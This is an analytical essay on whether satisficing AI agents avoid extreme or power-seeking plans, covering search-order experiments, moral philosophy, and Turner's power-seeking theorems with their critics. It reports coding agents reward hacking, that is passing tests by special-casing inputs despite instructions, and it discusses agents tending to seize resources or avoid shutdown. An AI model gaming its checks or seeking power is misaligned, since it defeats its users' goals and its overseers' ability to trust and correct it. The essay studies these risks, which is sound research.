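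Rubinstein and Salant also considered an observer who knows the available options but can't see their order. Such an observer can at most list every option that the person would choose under some order. For a satisficer, that list is the set of acceptable options, provided there is at least one. Someone who knows the paperclip agent's threshold but not its proposal order can therefore say only that it will take A, B, C or D.

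If the agent considers plans in random order, removing some of them never makes a remaining plan less likely to be chosen. In the shuffled list, removing plan A raises the chance of D from one quarter to one third. So restricting an agent's options makes it safer only if the restriction removes dangerous plans, and removing harmless ones can make a dangerous plan more likely to be chosen.

The theorem assumes that removing an option does not change the relative order of the others, which may not be true of people. In an online survey at Tel Aviv University, 131 students imagined editing a law journal with seven acceptable papers, numbered arbitrarily, and time to read only three. Papers 1, 2 and 3 were the choice of 39%, and another 19% chose the first, middle and last. Overall, 79% included paper 1 and only 14% included paper 5. On a list of nine, paper 5 would be in the middle, where more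 people might read it, so adding papers could raise its chances, contrary to the theorem.

### An experiment that recorded the search

Final choices alone reveal little about satisficing. If the search order can change from one choice to the next, any set of choices fits the model, because every option could have been acceptable and the chosen one found first. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, addressed this problem by recording how people's provisional choices changed as they searched.

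Each option was an amount of money, written in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions. Each screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options, and the New York University undergraduates started with one worth $0. In a standard version without a time limit, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time, and their choices were worth $3.12 less than the best option on average. With 40 options and seven operations each, they missed it 65% of the time.

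In the main version, 76 students faced 1,066 screens and could change their selection at any point within two minutes. The computer paid them for the option they had selected at a random moment, revealed only afterwards, so they had a reason to keep their best find selected. If people search one option at a time, each new selection should be worth at least as much as the last. For 68 of the 76 students, the selections fitted this pattern better than at least 95% of random simulations.

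Caplin and colleagues then estimated the value at which these 68 students stopped searching:

| Number of options | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A fixed threshold for each kind of screen matched about 86% of students' decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simpler and about 78% when they were harder, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule that students search for a fixed time fit poorly, because students who found a high value right away stopped quickly.

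The students' thresholds fell when the sums were harder, much as one would expect from Simon's principle. They also rose with the number of options. In Caplin and colleagues' model of optimal search, the threshold doesn't depend on the number of options if each one has a fixed cost to examine, so the students were apparently using a rule of thumb rather than the optimal threshold.

About 53% of the students in the main version searched the screen from top to bottom, and they found the best option less often when it was lower down. In another version, 21 students saw sums with one to nine operations and tended to examine the simpler ones first. Search order affected which amount the students took home, even though the instructions had told them that neither position nor complexity was related to value.

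The experiment found these habits in students reading a screen, and it gives no reason to expect them in a machine. The students also had no harmful options, and a poor search order cost them only a few dollars. An artificial agent that did have the same habits would probably evaluate a press before a scheme to seize every factory, because the press is much easier to assess.

### Coding agents that stop when the tests pass

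Coding agents resemble a first-found search in some respects. An AI model writes a program, runs a set of tests, revises the program if any test fails, and submits it once they all pass. The tests serve as the threshold. A program can pass by doing what the user wanted or by exploiting the tests, for example by returning a stored answer for each test input. Researchers call exploiting the tests *reward hacking*.

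*EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three of the proprietary coding agents it examined, even on problems with unambiguous specifications. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as capability rose. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on ambiguous problems, but that comparison is weak because there were only nine ambiguous problems, against 145 unambiguous ones. The paper also could not rule out that better models hack just as much but on harder tasks, so the general decline may be less reassuring than it looks.

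*SpecBench* (2026) offers some support for this worry. It set agents 30 larger programming tasks, from JSON parsers, which read a common data format, to operating system kernels. The agents could see one set of tests, and the researchers hid another. The agents passed the visible tests at a uniform rate, but their results on the hidden tests fell further behind as the tasks became more complex. The gap is an imperfect measure of hacking, because a program written in good faith can also fail in situations the visible tests leave out, but in either case the agent met the threshold without doing the task.

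The conditioning result suggests why harder tasks could have this effect. Suppose 10% of a generator's proposals are honest programs that pass and 0.1% are hacks that pass. About 1% of accepted programs are then hacks. On a harder task, honest successes might fall to 0.1% of proposals while hacks stay at 0.1%, and half of accepted programs would then be hacks. Real agents learn from failed attempts, so their proposals aren't independent, but the share of hacks still tends to rise whenever honest solutions become scarce faster than hacks do.

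In the extreme case, no honest solution passes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) used such tasks in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, a collection of programming problems with faulty tests that correct code fails. The instructions told agents not to change or bypass the tests and not to write special cases for the test inputs. Each agent could make up to 20 tool calls, and an automatic check labelled its work accepted if the visible tests passed. The check would reject any work that followed the instructions, so an agent that insisted on passing could choose only among forbidden programs, much as a paperclip agent with a threshold of 11 can choose only plan D.

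These results show that work can pass a test while defeating the test's purpose, and that current systems sometimes propose such work. They are weaker evidence about satisficing agents in general, because the threshold in these tasks belongs to the test rather than the model, and the models were trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn as much reward as possible. If passing tests earned reward during training, that training made the model more likely to propose programs that pass, including hacks. A satisficer built around such a model would consider plans in an order shaped by maximisation.

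The results also don't show that stopping at a threshold causes hacking. To test that, researchers would need to keep the model and the tests the same and change only the stopping rule, so that one agent submits the first program that passes while another keeps searching for a higher score. The paperclip calculation suggests that the first agent would choose fewer extreme plans when the generator rarely proposes them. But stopping early would not help on a task with faulty tests if the agent keeps searching until something passes.

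## Can the utility function itself break the tie?

A designer who doesn't want the choice to depend on the order in which plans are proposed could use the expected utilities the agent already has. The agent could take the acceptable plan with the highest expected utility, or the one closest to the threshold. An agent that takes the first acceptable plan it finds would do either if it first sorted its plans by expected utility, in descending order to get the highest or in ascending order to get the one closest to the threshold.

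An agent that breaks the tie by taking the highest score chooses as a maximiser would, because any non-empty acceptable set includes the maximiser's choice, plan D. Ranking by probability of success also gives D. The threshold then matters only if no plan reaches it. The agent also has to score every plan before it knows which is best, so it does the calculation that Simon proposed a threshold to avoid.

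### Doing just enough

The second rule looks more promising. With t = 9, plan A exceeds the threshold by 0.6, B by 0.9, C by 1 and D by 998,991. The agent therefore chooses A and runs the new press, as most people would want. The rule also fits the common picture of a satisficer as an agent that does no more than it has to.

In a seventh plan, D2, the agent seizes all the factories, as in plan D, but uses them to make only ten clips and succeeds with probability 0.95. The plan uses 1,000,000 units of resources, and its expected utility is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The table shows how far each plan lies above the two thresholds.

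| Plan | Above t = 9 | Above p = 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: new press | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| B: new press with a check | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| C: raffle ticket | 1 | fails |
| D: all factories | 998,991 | 0.049 |
| D2: all factories, ten clips | 0.5 | 0 |
| E: old press | fails | 0.01 |
| F: nothing | fails | fails |

D2 is the closest plan on both tests. An agent choosing at random among the five plans that now pass the expected-utility test would take D2 one time in five, while an agent following the just-enough rule would take it every time.

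The rule relies on a low score being a sign of a modest plan. That worked for plan D, which combines a huge seizure with a huge output. But expected utility measures the expected number of clips, and an agent could seize every factory and still make only a few. It could run a single new press, with the same 96% chance of making ten clips as in plan A. Both plans would score 9.6, so no rule based only on expected utility could distinguish them.

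The just-enough rule also gives the agent a reason to sabotage its own plans. Suppose the agent can loosen a bolt on the new press, which lowers the chance of ten clips from 96% to 90%. The expected utility drops to exactly 9, so the agent prefers the press with the loose bolt. If the agent could adjust all its plans this finely, it would lower both the harmless and the extreme ones to 9, and they would tie again.

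### The dispute over passing up the better option

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether it can be right to do less good than one could. Consequentialists judge an act by how good its outcome is, and the traditional version requires the best act available. This is so demanding that, as Slater notes in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, even a trip to the cinema is wrong if the time or money could do more good elsewhere. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote proposed a satisficing version, in which an act is right if its consequences are good enough. He also defended settling for less in private life, such as turning down a snack one would enjoy or accepting less than the highest possible offer for a house.

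In the same year, Philip Pettit objected that a person needs a reason to pass over the better option. The fact that it is better is already a reason to choose it. Being good enough hardly seems a reason to choose the worse option instead, since the better one is good enough too.

Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulated several versions of the view and argued that each one allows people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Someone might step in to produce a merely adequate result when doing nothing would have led to a better one, as in the case of the loosened bolt.

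Tim Mulgan had already given the objection a more violent form, which Turri sets out in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*. A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. Mary is standing on a bridge over the line and has four options, none of which costs her anything:

- She can throw down a heavy sandbag, which saves everyone.
- She can throw down a light sandbag, and two passengers die.
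- She can throw down Bob, an innocent bystander, and he and one passenger die.
- She can shoot Bob so that his body stops the trolley, and only he dies.

If throwing the light sandbag is good enough with two deaths, shooting Bob must be good enough with one. Plan D is in every acceptable set for the same reason. The just-enough rule doesn't solve the problem either. With the limit at two deaths, throwing the light sandbag ties with throwing Bob, because a count of deaths doesn't include how they happened.

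Maximising is safe for Mary on the bridge because her best option is harmless, but in the paperclip case in the table, a maximising agent seizes every factory. The number of deaths includes Bob's, whereas the number of clips leaves out everyone who lives near the factories. Bradley's objection has force when "better" covers everything that matters, but it gives us no reason to want an agent that maximises paperclips.

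### Replies that limit the burden

Turri answers Mulgan with a stricter definition of "good enough". An outcome qualifies only if it is at least as good as the best Mary could achieve without sacrificing something of real personal importance. None of her options requires her to sacrifice anything, so only the heavy sandbag qualifies.

Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, builds a theory on a similar idea. He argues that satisficing should set the limits within which a person maximises, and should play no part in the final choice. On his theory, an act is permissible unless some alternative does more good and its burden is either acceptable or no greater than the act's own. He measures an act's burden by the willpower it takes. Loosening the bolt is therefore impermissible, because leaving it alone does more good and takes no more willpower.

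To apply this structure to the seven plans, suppose we measure burden by resources used and accept up to 5 units. Plan A then rules out D2 because it scores higher and uses far fewer resources. The raffle ticket, which scores 10 and uses 1 unit, rules out A. Only the raffle ticket and plan D remain permissible. If we score plans by their probability of success instead, plans B and D remain.

Plan D is still allowed because Chappell's ceiling limits what morality can demand. People may go beyond it, provided they do as much good as they can at the level of burden they take on. This permission makes sense for someone who gives away more than duty requires. A designer who wants to exclude plan D needs a different kind of rule, one that sets a limit the agent may not exceed.

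Other philosophers doubt that Chappell's version works even in ethics. Slater objects that it can still permit a murder that takes slightly less effort than a better, harmless act, when both lie above the ceiling. Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, rejects any fixed ceiling. For example, someone who could take a spare bouquet to an elderly neighbour in bad weather isn't to blame for staying in his chair, even though going would be only a small burden. Someone stuck on a railway line may not blow up a full train to save himself, even though he will die if he doesn't.

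Weber instead compares the extra good that an alternative would bring with the extra burden it would impose:

(good of alternative − good of act) / (burden of alternative − burden of act).

If this ratio is high enough, the person must not settle for the easier act. Going from plan A to plan D produces about 999,000 more clips on average and uses about 1,000,000 more units of resources, or roughly one extra clip per extra unit. If half a clip per unit were enough, the agent would be obliged to reject plan A. Weber's proposal assumes that the good being compared is the moral good. If we replace it with clips, the formula doesn't count harm to other people.

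### Wanting enough, and settling for less

Tucker (2016) suggests in *How to think about satisficing* that the two sides may partly be arguing about different things. He distinguishes two ways of knowingly taking a worse option. In the first, which he calls *motivated submaximization*, a person aims at as much good as possible but passes up the best option because of some other consideration, such as another person's rights. In the second, a person wants a certain amount for its own sake and takes an option because it provides that amount. Only the second is satisficing in Tucker's strict sense.

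He draws the distinction for people who know all their options and how they rank, so ignorance can't excuse either of them. The paperclip agent is in the same position when it can see the whole table.

By this standard, most defences of satisficing defend something else. Slote's moderate person always has a reason to choose the best, but turns down a snack because he doesn't need it. Tucker counts this lack of need as a separate consideration that weighs against the benefit of eating.

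Tucker found no good argument for strict satisficing, but he also thinks the main objections to it fail. The demand for a reason rests on two premises: that a better option always gives us some reason to choose it, and that anyone who has such a reason needs an opposing consideration before choosing something else. Tucker accepts the first premise but rejects the second, because he thinks some reasons *require* and others only *justify*. The pain of an operation is a reason that requires, since it makes it wrong to have the operation unless something outweighs the pain. A reason that only justifies makes a choice appropriate without making it wrong to choose differently.

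Tucker's proposal, Asymmetry, applies this to the threshold. The fact that one option is better than another always justifies choosing it, but requires choosing it only when the other isn't good enough. Someone who could have 9,000,001 units of well-being may therefore take 9,000,000. Critics find it hard to imagine a reason that justifies without requiring anything, but Tucker replies that they have offered no argument against such reasons. His reply seems fair, though he admits that the dispute remains in a kind of stalemate.

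Tucker also answers Bradley's complaint that a satisficer has no reason to reject the best option. Nine million units of well-being are a very good reason to choose the option that contains them, and so to pass over the alternatives. The same reason supports the larger option, since it contains those nine million units too. Tucker compares this to Buridan's ass, the donkey caught between two equally good piles of hay. If a simple utilitarian can give 50 units of well-being to either Joe or Jack, the reason for helping one is equally a reason for helping the other.

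A reason that supports several options leaves the chooser free among them. This is attractive in a moral theory because it gives people some room to live as they like. But it brings back the original problem for the paperclip agent, since "it will make enough clips on average" supports A, B, C, D and D2 alike. Tucker points out that a person who only wants enough can take the best option without being incoherent. If his defence succeeds, it shows that the agent may reasonably choose the press over the factories, but it gives no grounds for predicting that the agent will.

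### Is the other aim the missing rule?

Motivated submaximization looks more useful to a designer, because the other consideration could settle the choice. Tucker lists four familiar kinds, some of which would help much more than others.

Respect for rights helps the most. If the agent may not take other people's factories, D and D2 are ruled out, however many clips they make. The agent still needs a way to choose among A, B and C, and if it goes back to maximising expected clips, it will buy the raffle ticket.

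Special ties to particular people are less dependable. They can justify doing what is best for one's own family even when something else would do more good overall. An agent similarly loyal to its owner might favour plan D if the owner would gain from controlling every factory.

The other two kinds explain why someone may take less than the best, but they don't determine which option to take. When two goods have no common measure, a person can accept less of one to get more of the other, but neither good determines how much to trade. If a genie offers any level of well-being, there is always a higher level. Many philosophers think it is rational to name some very high level and stop, but the absence of a best level doesn't determine which level to name.

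So another aim can break the tie if it separates plans by something the utility function leaves out. A wish to see every factory painted green would also break the tie, but in favour of D or D2.

The house-hunter described by Schmidtz has such an aim, because he satisfices in choosing a house in order to optimise his life as a whole. An artificial agent built the same way would treat nine clips as a minimum and choose the plan meeting it that best served its broader goal. It would choose the press over the factories if that goal gave enough weight to the people who live near the factories. If the goal left those people out, the agent would have no reason to avoid harming them, just as the stock-market maximiser had no reason to avoid a crash.

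## How often does a random choice among acceptable plans fall on a power-seeking one?

An agent with no broader goal could pick one of its acceptable plans at random, with equal chances. The expected-utility rule and the probability rule each accept four of the six paperclip plans, including D, so the agent would seize all the factories one time in four under either rule.

As with the shuffled list, this figure depends on how the list divides the possibilities into plans. If the agent can seize the factories in 97 equally effective ways, such as by starting in any of 97 towns, the expected-utility rule accepts 100 plans, and a random draw has a 97% chance of picking a seizure. If the list instead counts the seizure as one plan and includes 97 starting times for the new press as separate plans, the chance of a seizure falls to 1%.

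One way to stop this is to treat two plans as the same if they give the same probability to every number of clips. The 97 seizures would then merge into one. But running a new press would also merge with seizing every factory to run just one. A base distribution avoids the problem by giving each plan a weight, so dividing a plan only divides its weight.

We still have some reason to expect power-seeking plans to be numerous. An agent that controls every factory can make cars, spoons or paperclips in almost any quantity, while an agent with one press can make a few paperclips. If we count each distinct result once, an agent can reach more results by gaining power than by going without it. The best-known argument that satisficers tend to seek power builds on this difference.

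### Turner's satisficer

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner defined a satisficer as an agent that picks uniformly at random among the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold. The options are *outcome lotteries*, which are lists giving the probability of every possible outcome. Let C be the finite set of lotteries the agent can bring about, and let X be some part of C. Then

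If the agent chooses uniformly at random among the lotteries in C with expected utility of at least t, the probability that it picks one from X is the number of those lotteries in X divided by the total number of them in C.

If no lottery reaches the threshold, Turner sets the value to 0. Turner and Tadepalli use the same definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). This agent chooses exactly as the agent with the shuffled list does.

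The definition settles what to count, but the count then depends on how outcomes are listed. Two plans with the same probabilities for every outcome are one lottery, so the 97 seizures count separately only if the list of outcomes records where each seizure began.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal behaviour tend towards power. Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption that the agent always chooses optimally. They use a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost kills the player if he goes left, and he can end up with a cherry or an apple if he goes right. They call going right power-seeking because the player has options only if he stays alive.

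### Three fruits and six goals

Turner's simplest illustration is a robot that must choose a banana, an apple or a cherry. If it values one fruit at 3, another at 2 and the third at 1, there are six ways to assign these values. The table gives the chance that a satisficing robot takes the cherry.

| Utility of banana, apple, cherry | Chance of cherry at t = 3 | Chance of cherry at t = 2 | Chance of cherry at t = 1 |
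|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

At t = 3 only the favourite fruit is acceptable, so the robot behaves like a maximiser. It takes the banana or the apple under four assignments and the cherry under two. At t = 2 two fruits are acceptable. Under two assignments these are the banana and the apple, so the robot must take one of them. Under the other four, they are the cherry and one other fruit, and the robot is equally likely to take either. No assignment therefore makes the robot more likely to take the cherry than to take one of the other two. At t = 1 every fruit is acceptable, and under all six assignments the robot is twice as likely to take the banana or the apple as it is to take the cherry.

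Averaged over the six rows, the robot has a one-in-three chance of choosing the cherry at every threshold. Lowering t spreads its choices more evenly within each row but doesn't make the pair less likely overall. If the cherry stood for the harmless option, a satisficer with an unknown goal would choose it no more often than a maximiser with an unknown goal.

The Pac-Man version has the same pattern. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3, Turner and Tadepalli find that the agent is more likely to end up with a fruit than with the ghost under two of the utility assignments, and equally likely to end up with either under the other four.

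### Why the pair comes out ahead

The general theorem compares two sets of lotteries, A and B, using three definitions:

- The *orbit* of a utility function is the set of all functions that result from reassigning its utilities among the outcomes. The six rows of the table form one orbit.
- An *involution* swaps some outcomes in pairs and leaves the rest alone. Applying it twice restores the original arrangement.
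- B *contains n copies* of A if there are n involutions that each turn A into a part of B, and each leaves the parts made by the others unchanged.

Swapping cherry and apple turns the set {cherry} into {apple} and leaves the banana alone. Swapping cherry and banana turns {cherry} into {banana} and leaves the apple alone. The set {apple, banana} therefore contains two copies of {cherry}.

Suppose B contains n copies of A, and each involution leaves the agent's full set of options C unchanged. Then, by the theorem, the utility functions in every orbit that make the agent more likely to pick from B than from A outnumber those that do the reverse by at least n to 1, not counting ties. The fruit table meets the two-to-one minimum exactly at t = 3 and exceeds it at t = 2 and t = 1.

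The proof needs two properties of the satisficer. First, its choice doesn't depend on how outcomes are labeled, so if we swap two outcomes and also swap their utilities, the choice probabilities swap too. Second, it is at least as likely to pick from a set as from any part of that set.

Now take any assignment u that makes the robot more likely to take the cherry than one of the pair. Swap the utilities of cherry and apple, and call the result u′. Writing f for the probability of a choice,

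f(pair | u′) ≥ f(apple | u′) = f(cherry | u) > f(pair | u) ≥ f(apple | u) = f(cherry | u′).

The equalities hold because labels don't matter, and the ≥ steps hold because the apple is part of the pair. So under u′ the robot is more likely to take one of the pair. Swapping cherry and banana gives another assignment with the same result.

These two assignments can't coincide, because swapping the cherry and apple always makes the apple more likely than the banana, while swapping the cherry and banana always does the opposite. Every assignment that favours the cherry therefore has two of its own that favour the pair, so the ratio is at least two to one.

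### Rules that use only expected utility

The proof doesn't use the threshold. Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to every rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities. Such a rule can't treat two options with the same expected utility differently.

The result holds for agents that maximise expected utility, agents that minimise it, and agents that follow the just-enough rule. It also holds for an agent that samples several options at random and takes the best, one that is merely more likely to choose better options, and one that tosses a coin to decide whether to maximise or satisfice. It holds for quantilisers if their base distribution gives every option the same weight. A designer therefore can't avoid the n-to-1 ratio by finding a cleverer way to process expected utilities.

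Rules that use other information can avoid it. Suppose the fruit robot always examines the cherry first and stops at the first acceptable fruit. With t = 2, it takes the cherry whenever the cherry is worth 2 or 3, which happens in four of the six assignments, so the ratio is now two to one in favour of the cherry. The first step of the proof fails because swapping the utilities of the cherry and the apple doesn't swap the order in which the robot examines them.

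A cap on resources works similarly, because it excludes plan D whatever the utilities are. Jobst Heitzig's reply to Turner also goes beyond expected utility by adding separate safety criteria.

### Counting goals instead of plans

The theorem doesn't apply to the six paperclip plans as they stand. Plan A makes ten clips with probability 0.96, while plan D makes a million with probability 0.999. Swapping outcomes can't change 0.96 into 0.999, so D is not a copy of A.

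A different set of options does fit. Suppose the agent can do nothing, run a press that makes ten paperclips, or seize the factories and make any one of 97 other products. The press plan and each seizure plan succeed with probability 0.96 and otherwise produce nothing. Swapping the outcome "ten paperclips" with any of the 97 products turns the press plan into the seizure plan for that product, so the set of seizure plans contains 97 copies of the press plan.

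Now let the agent value ten paperclips at 10 and everything else at 0. With t = 9, only the press is acceptable, so the agent always runs it. The orbit of this utility function has 99 members, one for each result that could be worth 10. The agent seizes the factories under 97 of them, runs the press under one, and does nothing under the one that values having nothing.

The ratio of 97 to 1 is correct, but it mostly describes agents that want cars or spoons. The agent that wants paperclips has no chance of seizing a factory. In the opening example, by contrast, all 97 seizures served the agent's own goal, so it would pick one 97% of the time if it chose at random.

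To turn the ratio into a prediction, we have to assume how likely each goal is. If every function in the orbit is equally likely, the chance of a seizure is 97/99, or about 98%. If the designers reliably produce an agent that wants ten paperclips, the chance is zero.

Turner argued in 2021 that this makes alignment hard. If most outcomes in the larger set are bad, there are at least n ways for things to go wrong for every way they could go right, and in one of his toy examples n was 10^182. But this shows that a good result is improbable only if designers' mistakes are spread fairly evenly over the orbit. Turner and Tadepalli are more cautious, and say their results do not prove that people will build unaligned AI agents that seek power over the world. They list several exceptions, including an AI that shares human interests and one that nobody can redirect by changing its parameters.

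The ratio also depends on what gets swapped. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player can begin by moving up, down, left or right, or by jumping. In their example, every opening action except moving down leads to death. If rewards attach to the opening actions, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour one of the four alternatives to moving down. If rewards attach instead to where the player ends up, most reward functions favour moving down, because it is the only way to reach more than one ending.

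### When having more options isn't enough

Size alone doesn't guarantee that a set is more likely, though readers often summarise the theorem as "larger sets are more likely". Turner gave a counterexample with three outcomes. Set A contains one lottery, which gives the first outcome for certain. Set B contains two lotteries, which split the probability between the other two outcomes 30–70 and 70–30. B is larger but contains no copy of A, because swapping outcomes can't turn a certainty into a gamble.

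The ratio can also reverse. Suppose the first outcome is a cherry, the gambles are between a banana and an apple, the three fruits have utilities 10, 9 and 0 in some order, and t = 9. If the cherry is worth 10 or 9, only the cherry is acceptable, because one of the other fruits is worth 0 and the better gamble averages at most 7. If the cherry is worth 0, the gambles average 9.3 and 9.7, so only they are acceptable. The agent therefore takes the cherry under four of the six assignments, although the gambles outnumber it two to one.

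The simplest form of the theorem also assumes that if one utility function is possible, all its rearrangements are possible too. People tend to write smoother functions than a typical rearrangement. Someone who wants paperclips will usually value 11 clips slightly more than 10 and slightly less than 12, whereas a typical rearrangement might place a high value on 9 clips and 1,000,000 clips but not on 10. A reader who raised this point with Turner expected the basic argument to hold for most natural functions, but was unsure how far it would generalise.

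Turner and Tadepalli address part of this problem. Their general definition requires only that the permitted functions include the swapped ones used in the proof. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, a reward function might give a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch or amulet the player holds at the end. The swaps exchange those four amounts rather than the values of individual screens. An agent that stays in the first room because a key is worth more than a sword might leave if those two values were swapped. But an agent that only counts paperclips has a single amount, the value of a clip, so there is nothing to swap it with.

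### Does the theorem describe trained systems?

Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better training methods produce agents that are easier to redirect by changing their rewards. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, can't get out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* whatever the reward. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores far more of the game, so changing its rewards can probably change where it goes. They infer that the agents of their time were safe partly because they couldn't carry out complicated plans, and that sufficiently capable agents will tend to seek power under most reward functions. They acknowledge that parts of this argument are speculative.

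Turner later became much more critical of the earlier theorem about optimal agents. In May 2023 he added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He mainly objected that it gave an unrealistic picture of reward. In reinforcement learning, rewards change a network during training, but the trained network need not aim to get reward. Rearranging the rewards therefore doesn't necessarily rearrange the agent's goals in the same way. He later wrote that confusing rewards with goals had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems.

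Turner's verdict only partly applies to the 2022 theorem. In the same note, he said that work treats reward functions more realistically, and he still considered it informative about agents that make decisions based on how many diamonds or paperclips will result. A satisficer in his sense is such an agent by definition, but it is uncertain whether training would produce one.

### Could the agent easily have had other values?

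In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that a count of utility functions doesn't justify a prediction about behavior. He mainly criticizes the theorem about optimal agents, but many of his points also apply to its successors. His example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He would rob her if the values were swapped, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had those values. If we add blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, some crime is the best option in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements of the values, but he is no more likely to become a criminal.

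This is a good objection to treating all the functions in an orbit as equally likely. How much it reassures us about AI depends on how reliably training produces the intended values. Thorstad thinks that a capable agent with reasonably good training data would see that disempowering humanity is wrong even if its moral learning were far from perfect. The objection is weaker against the one-in-four chance in the paperclip case, because the agent there values exactly what its designers told it to value, and plan D is still acceptable.

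Thorstad also argues that a designer could exploit the theorem. It predicts that optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down, because an agent that has shut down can reach only one state. The designer could replace that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then the danger has an easy fix. The defender could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then we can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states.

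Dreamland would work for an agent that literally draws at random. Listing 97 starting times for the new press is a small version of it, and it cuts the chance of a seizure from 25% to 1%. But the advantage disappears if the agent comes up with its own plans and divides its plans for a seizure just as finely.

Even if agents keep their options open, as predicted, this wouldn't show that they threaten humanity. One must also show that they would seek power to a catastrophic degree, at the expense of everything else they value. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the argument, Thorstad (2024) added that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents.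 He concluded that the theorems show, at most, that designers need to use some judgement.

### Agents with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what would follow if the assumption that Thorstad rejects were true. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent that maximises expected utility and has randomly sampled desires. Across the possible desires, no possible world is better on average than any other, values are as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and the value of one world gives no information about the value of another. Gallow proves that in any one-off choice, this agent is as likely to prefer one plan to another as the other way round.

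The fruit example shows that this result and Turner and Tadepalli's can both hold, though they appear to conflict. The cherry is worth more than the apple in three of the six assignments and more than the banana in three, but more than both in only two. So the robot is more likely to prefer something in the larger set, even though each pairwise comparison is even. A critic similarly argued that most of the best sequences of actions might begin by improving technology, even if any two sequences are equally likely to be preferred. Gallow replied that he was confident only in what he had proved, not in what random desires would favour in the critic's example.

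He does find three biases, one of which is towards choices that leave more choices for later. Suppose the agent sees a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With five prizes, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it takes the first prize only a fifth of the time.

A satisficer that looks ahead and draws at random from all the acceptable prizes behaves almost identically, because every prize has the same chance. It therefore still prefers to keep its options open. This preference is weaker in a satisficer that takes the first acceptable prize it finds. If each prize has an even chance of being good enough, it stops on the first day half the time.

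Gallow denies that this bias amounts to power-seeking. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if the agent survives. An agent with random desires is more likely to choose roulette, because more of the possible plans begin with it. Keeping future choices open can therefore conflict with staying alive. A future without people might also contain fewer choices for the agent, because people's actions often force it to make decisions.

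The other two biases are towards keeping one's current desires and towards leaving less to chance. If random desires follow a bell curve, the agent is more likely to choose a plan whose probability is concentrated on few worlds. Gallow measures this concentration by squaring the probability of each world, adding the squares and taking the square root. A plan with only one possible outcome scores 1. If each plan's success and failure count as separate worlds, the checked press and the raffle ticket both score about 0.990, because the press is as likely to succeed as the ticket is to lose. Plan D scores 0.999 and doing nothing scores 1, so this bias slightly favours doing nothing over seizing the factories.

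For a satisficer, the direction of the bias depends on the threshold. The expected utilities of concentrated plans vary more across random desires, so these plans are more likely to pass a threshold above the average and less likely to pass one below it.

### When power is close to absolute

The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he also considers a maximiser with a random utility function, but assumes less about how the utilities are distributed. He assumes that outcomes are interchangeable, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. He measures power by the range of lotteries the agent can bring about.

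If one position offers every lottery that a second does, and others too, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position's range of lotteries extends beyond the second's in every direction, the agent chooses the first with probability 1, and would even take a small enough risk to get there. This is because, whatever lottery the agent would choose in the second position, the first lets it shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

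Real choices rarely have this structure, because gaining some abilities usually means giving up others. Tarsney also considers positions whose available lotteries match only after outcomes are swapped, as in Turner's copy relation. A position that offers a copy of everything another offers, and more, is at least as likely to be chosen, but it need not be strictly more likely. In his example, going up gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes, while going down allows a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down offers a copy of that lottery and one more option. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down. These preferences are equally likely, so going down is no more likely than going up.

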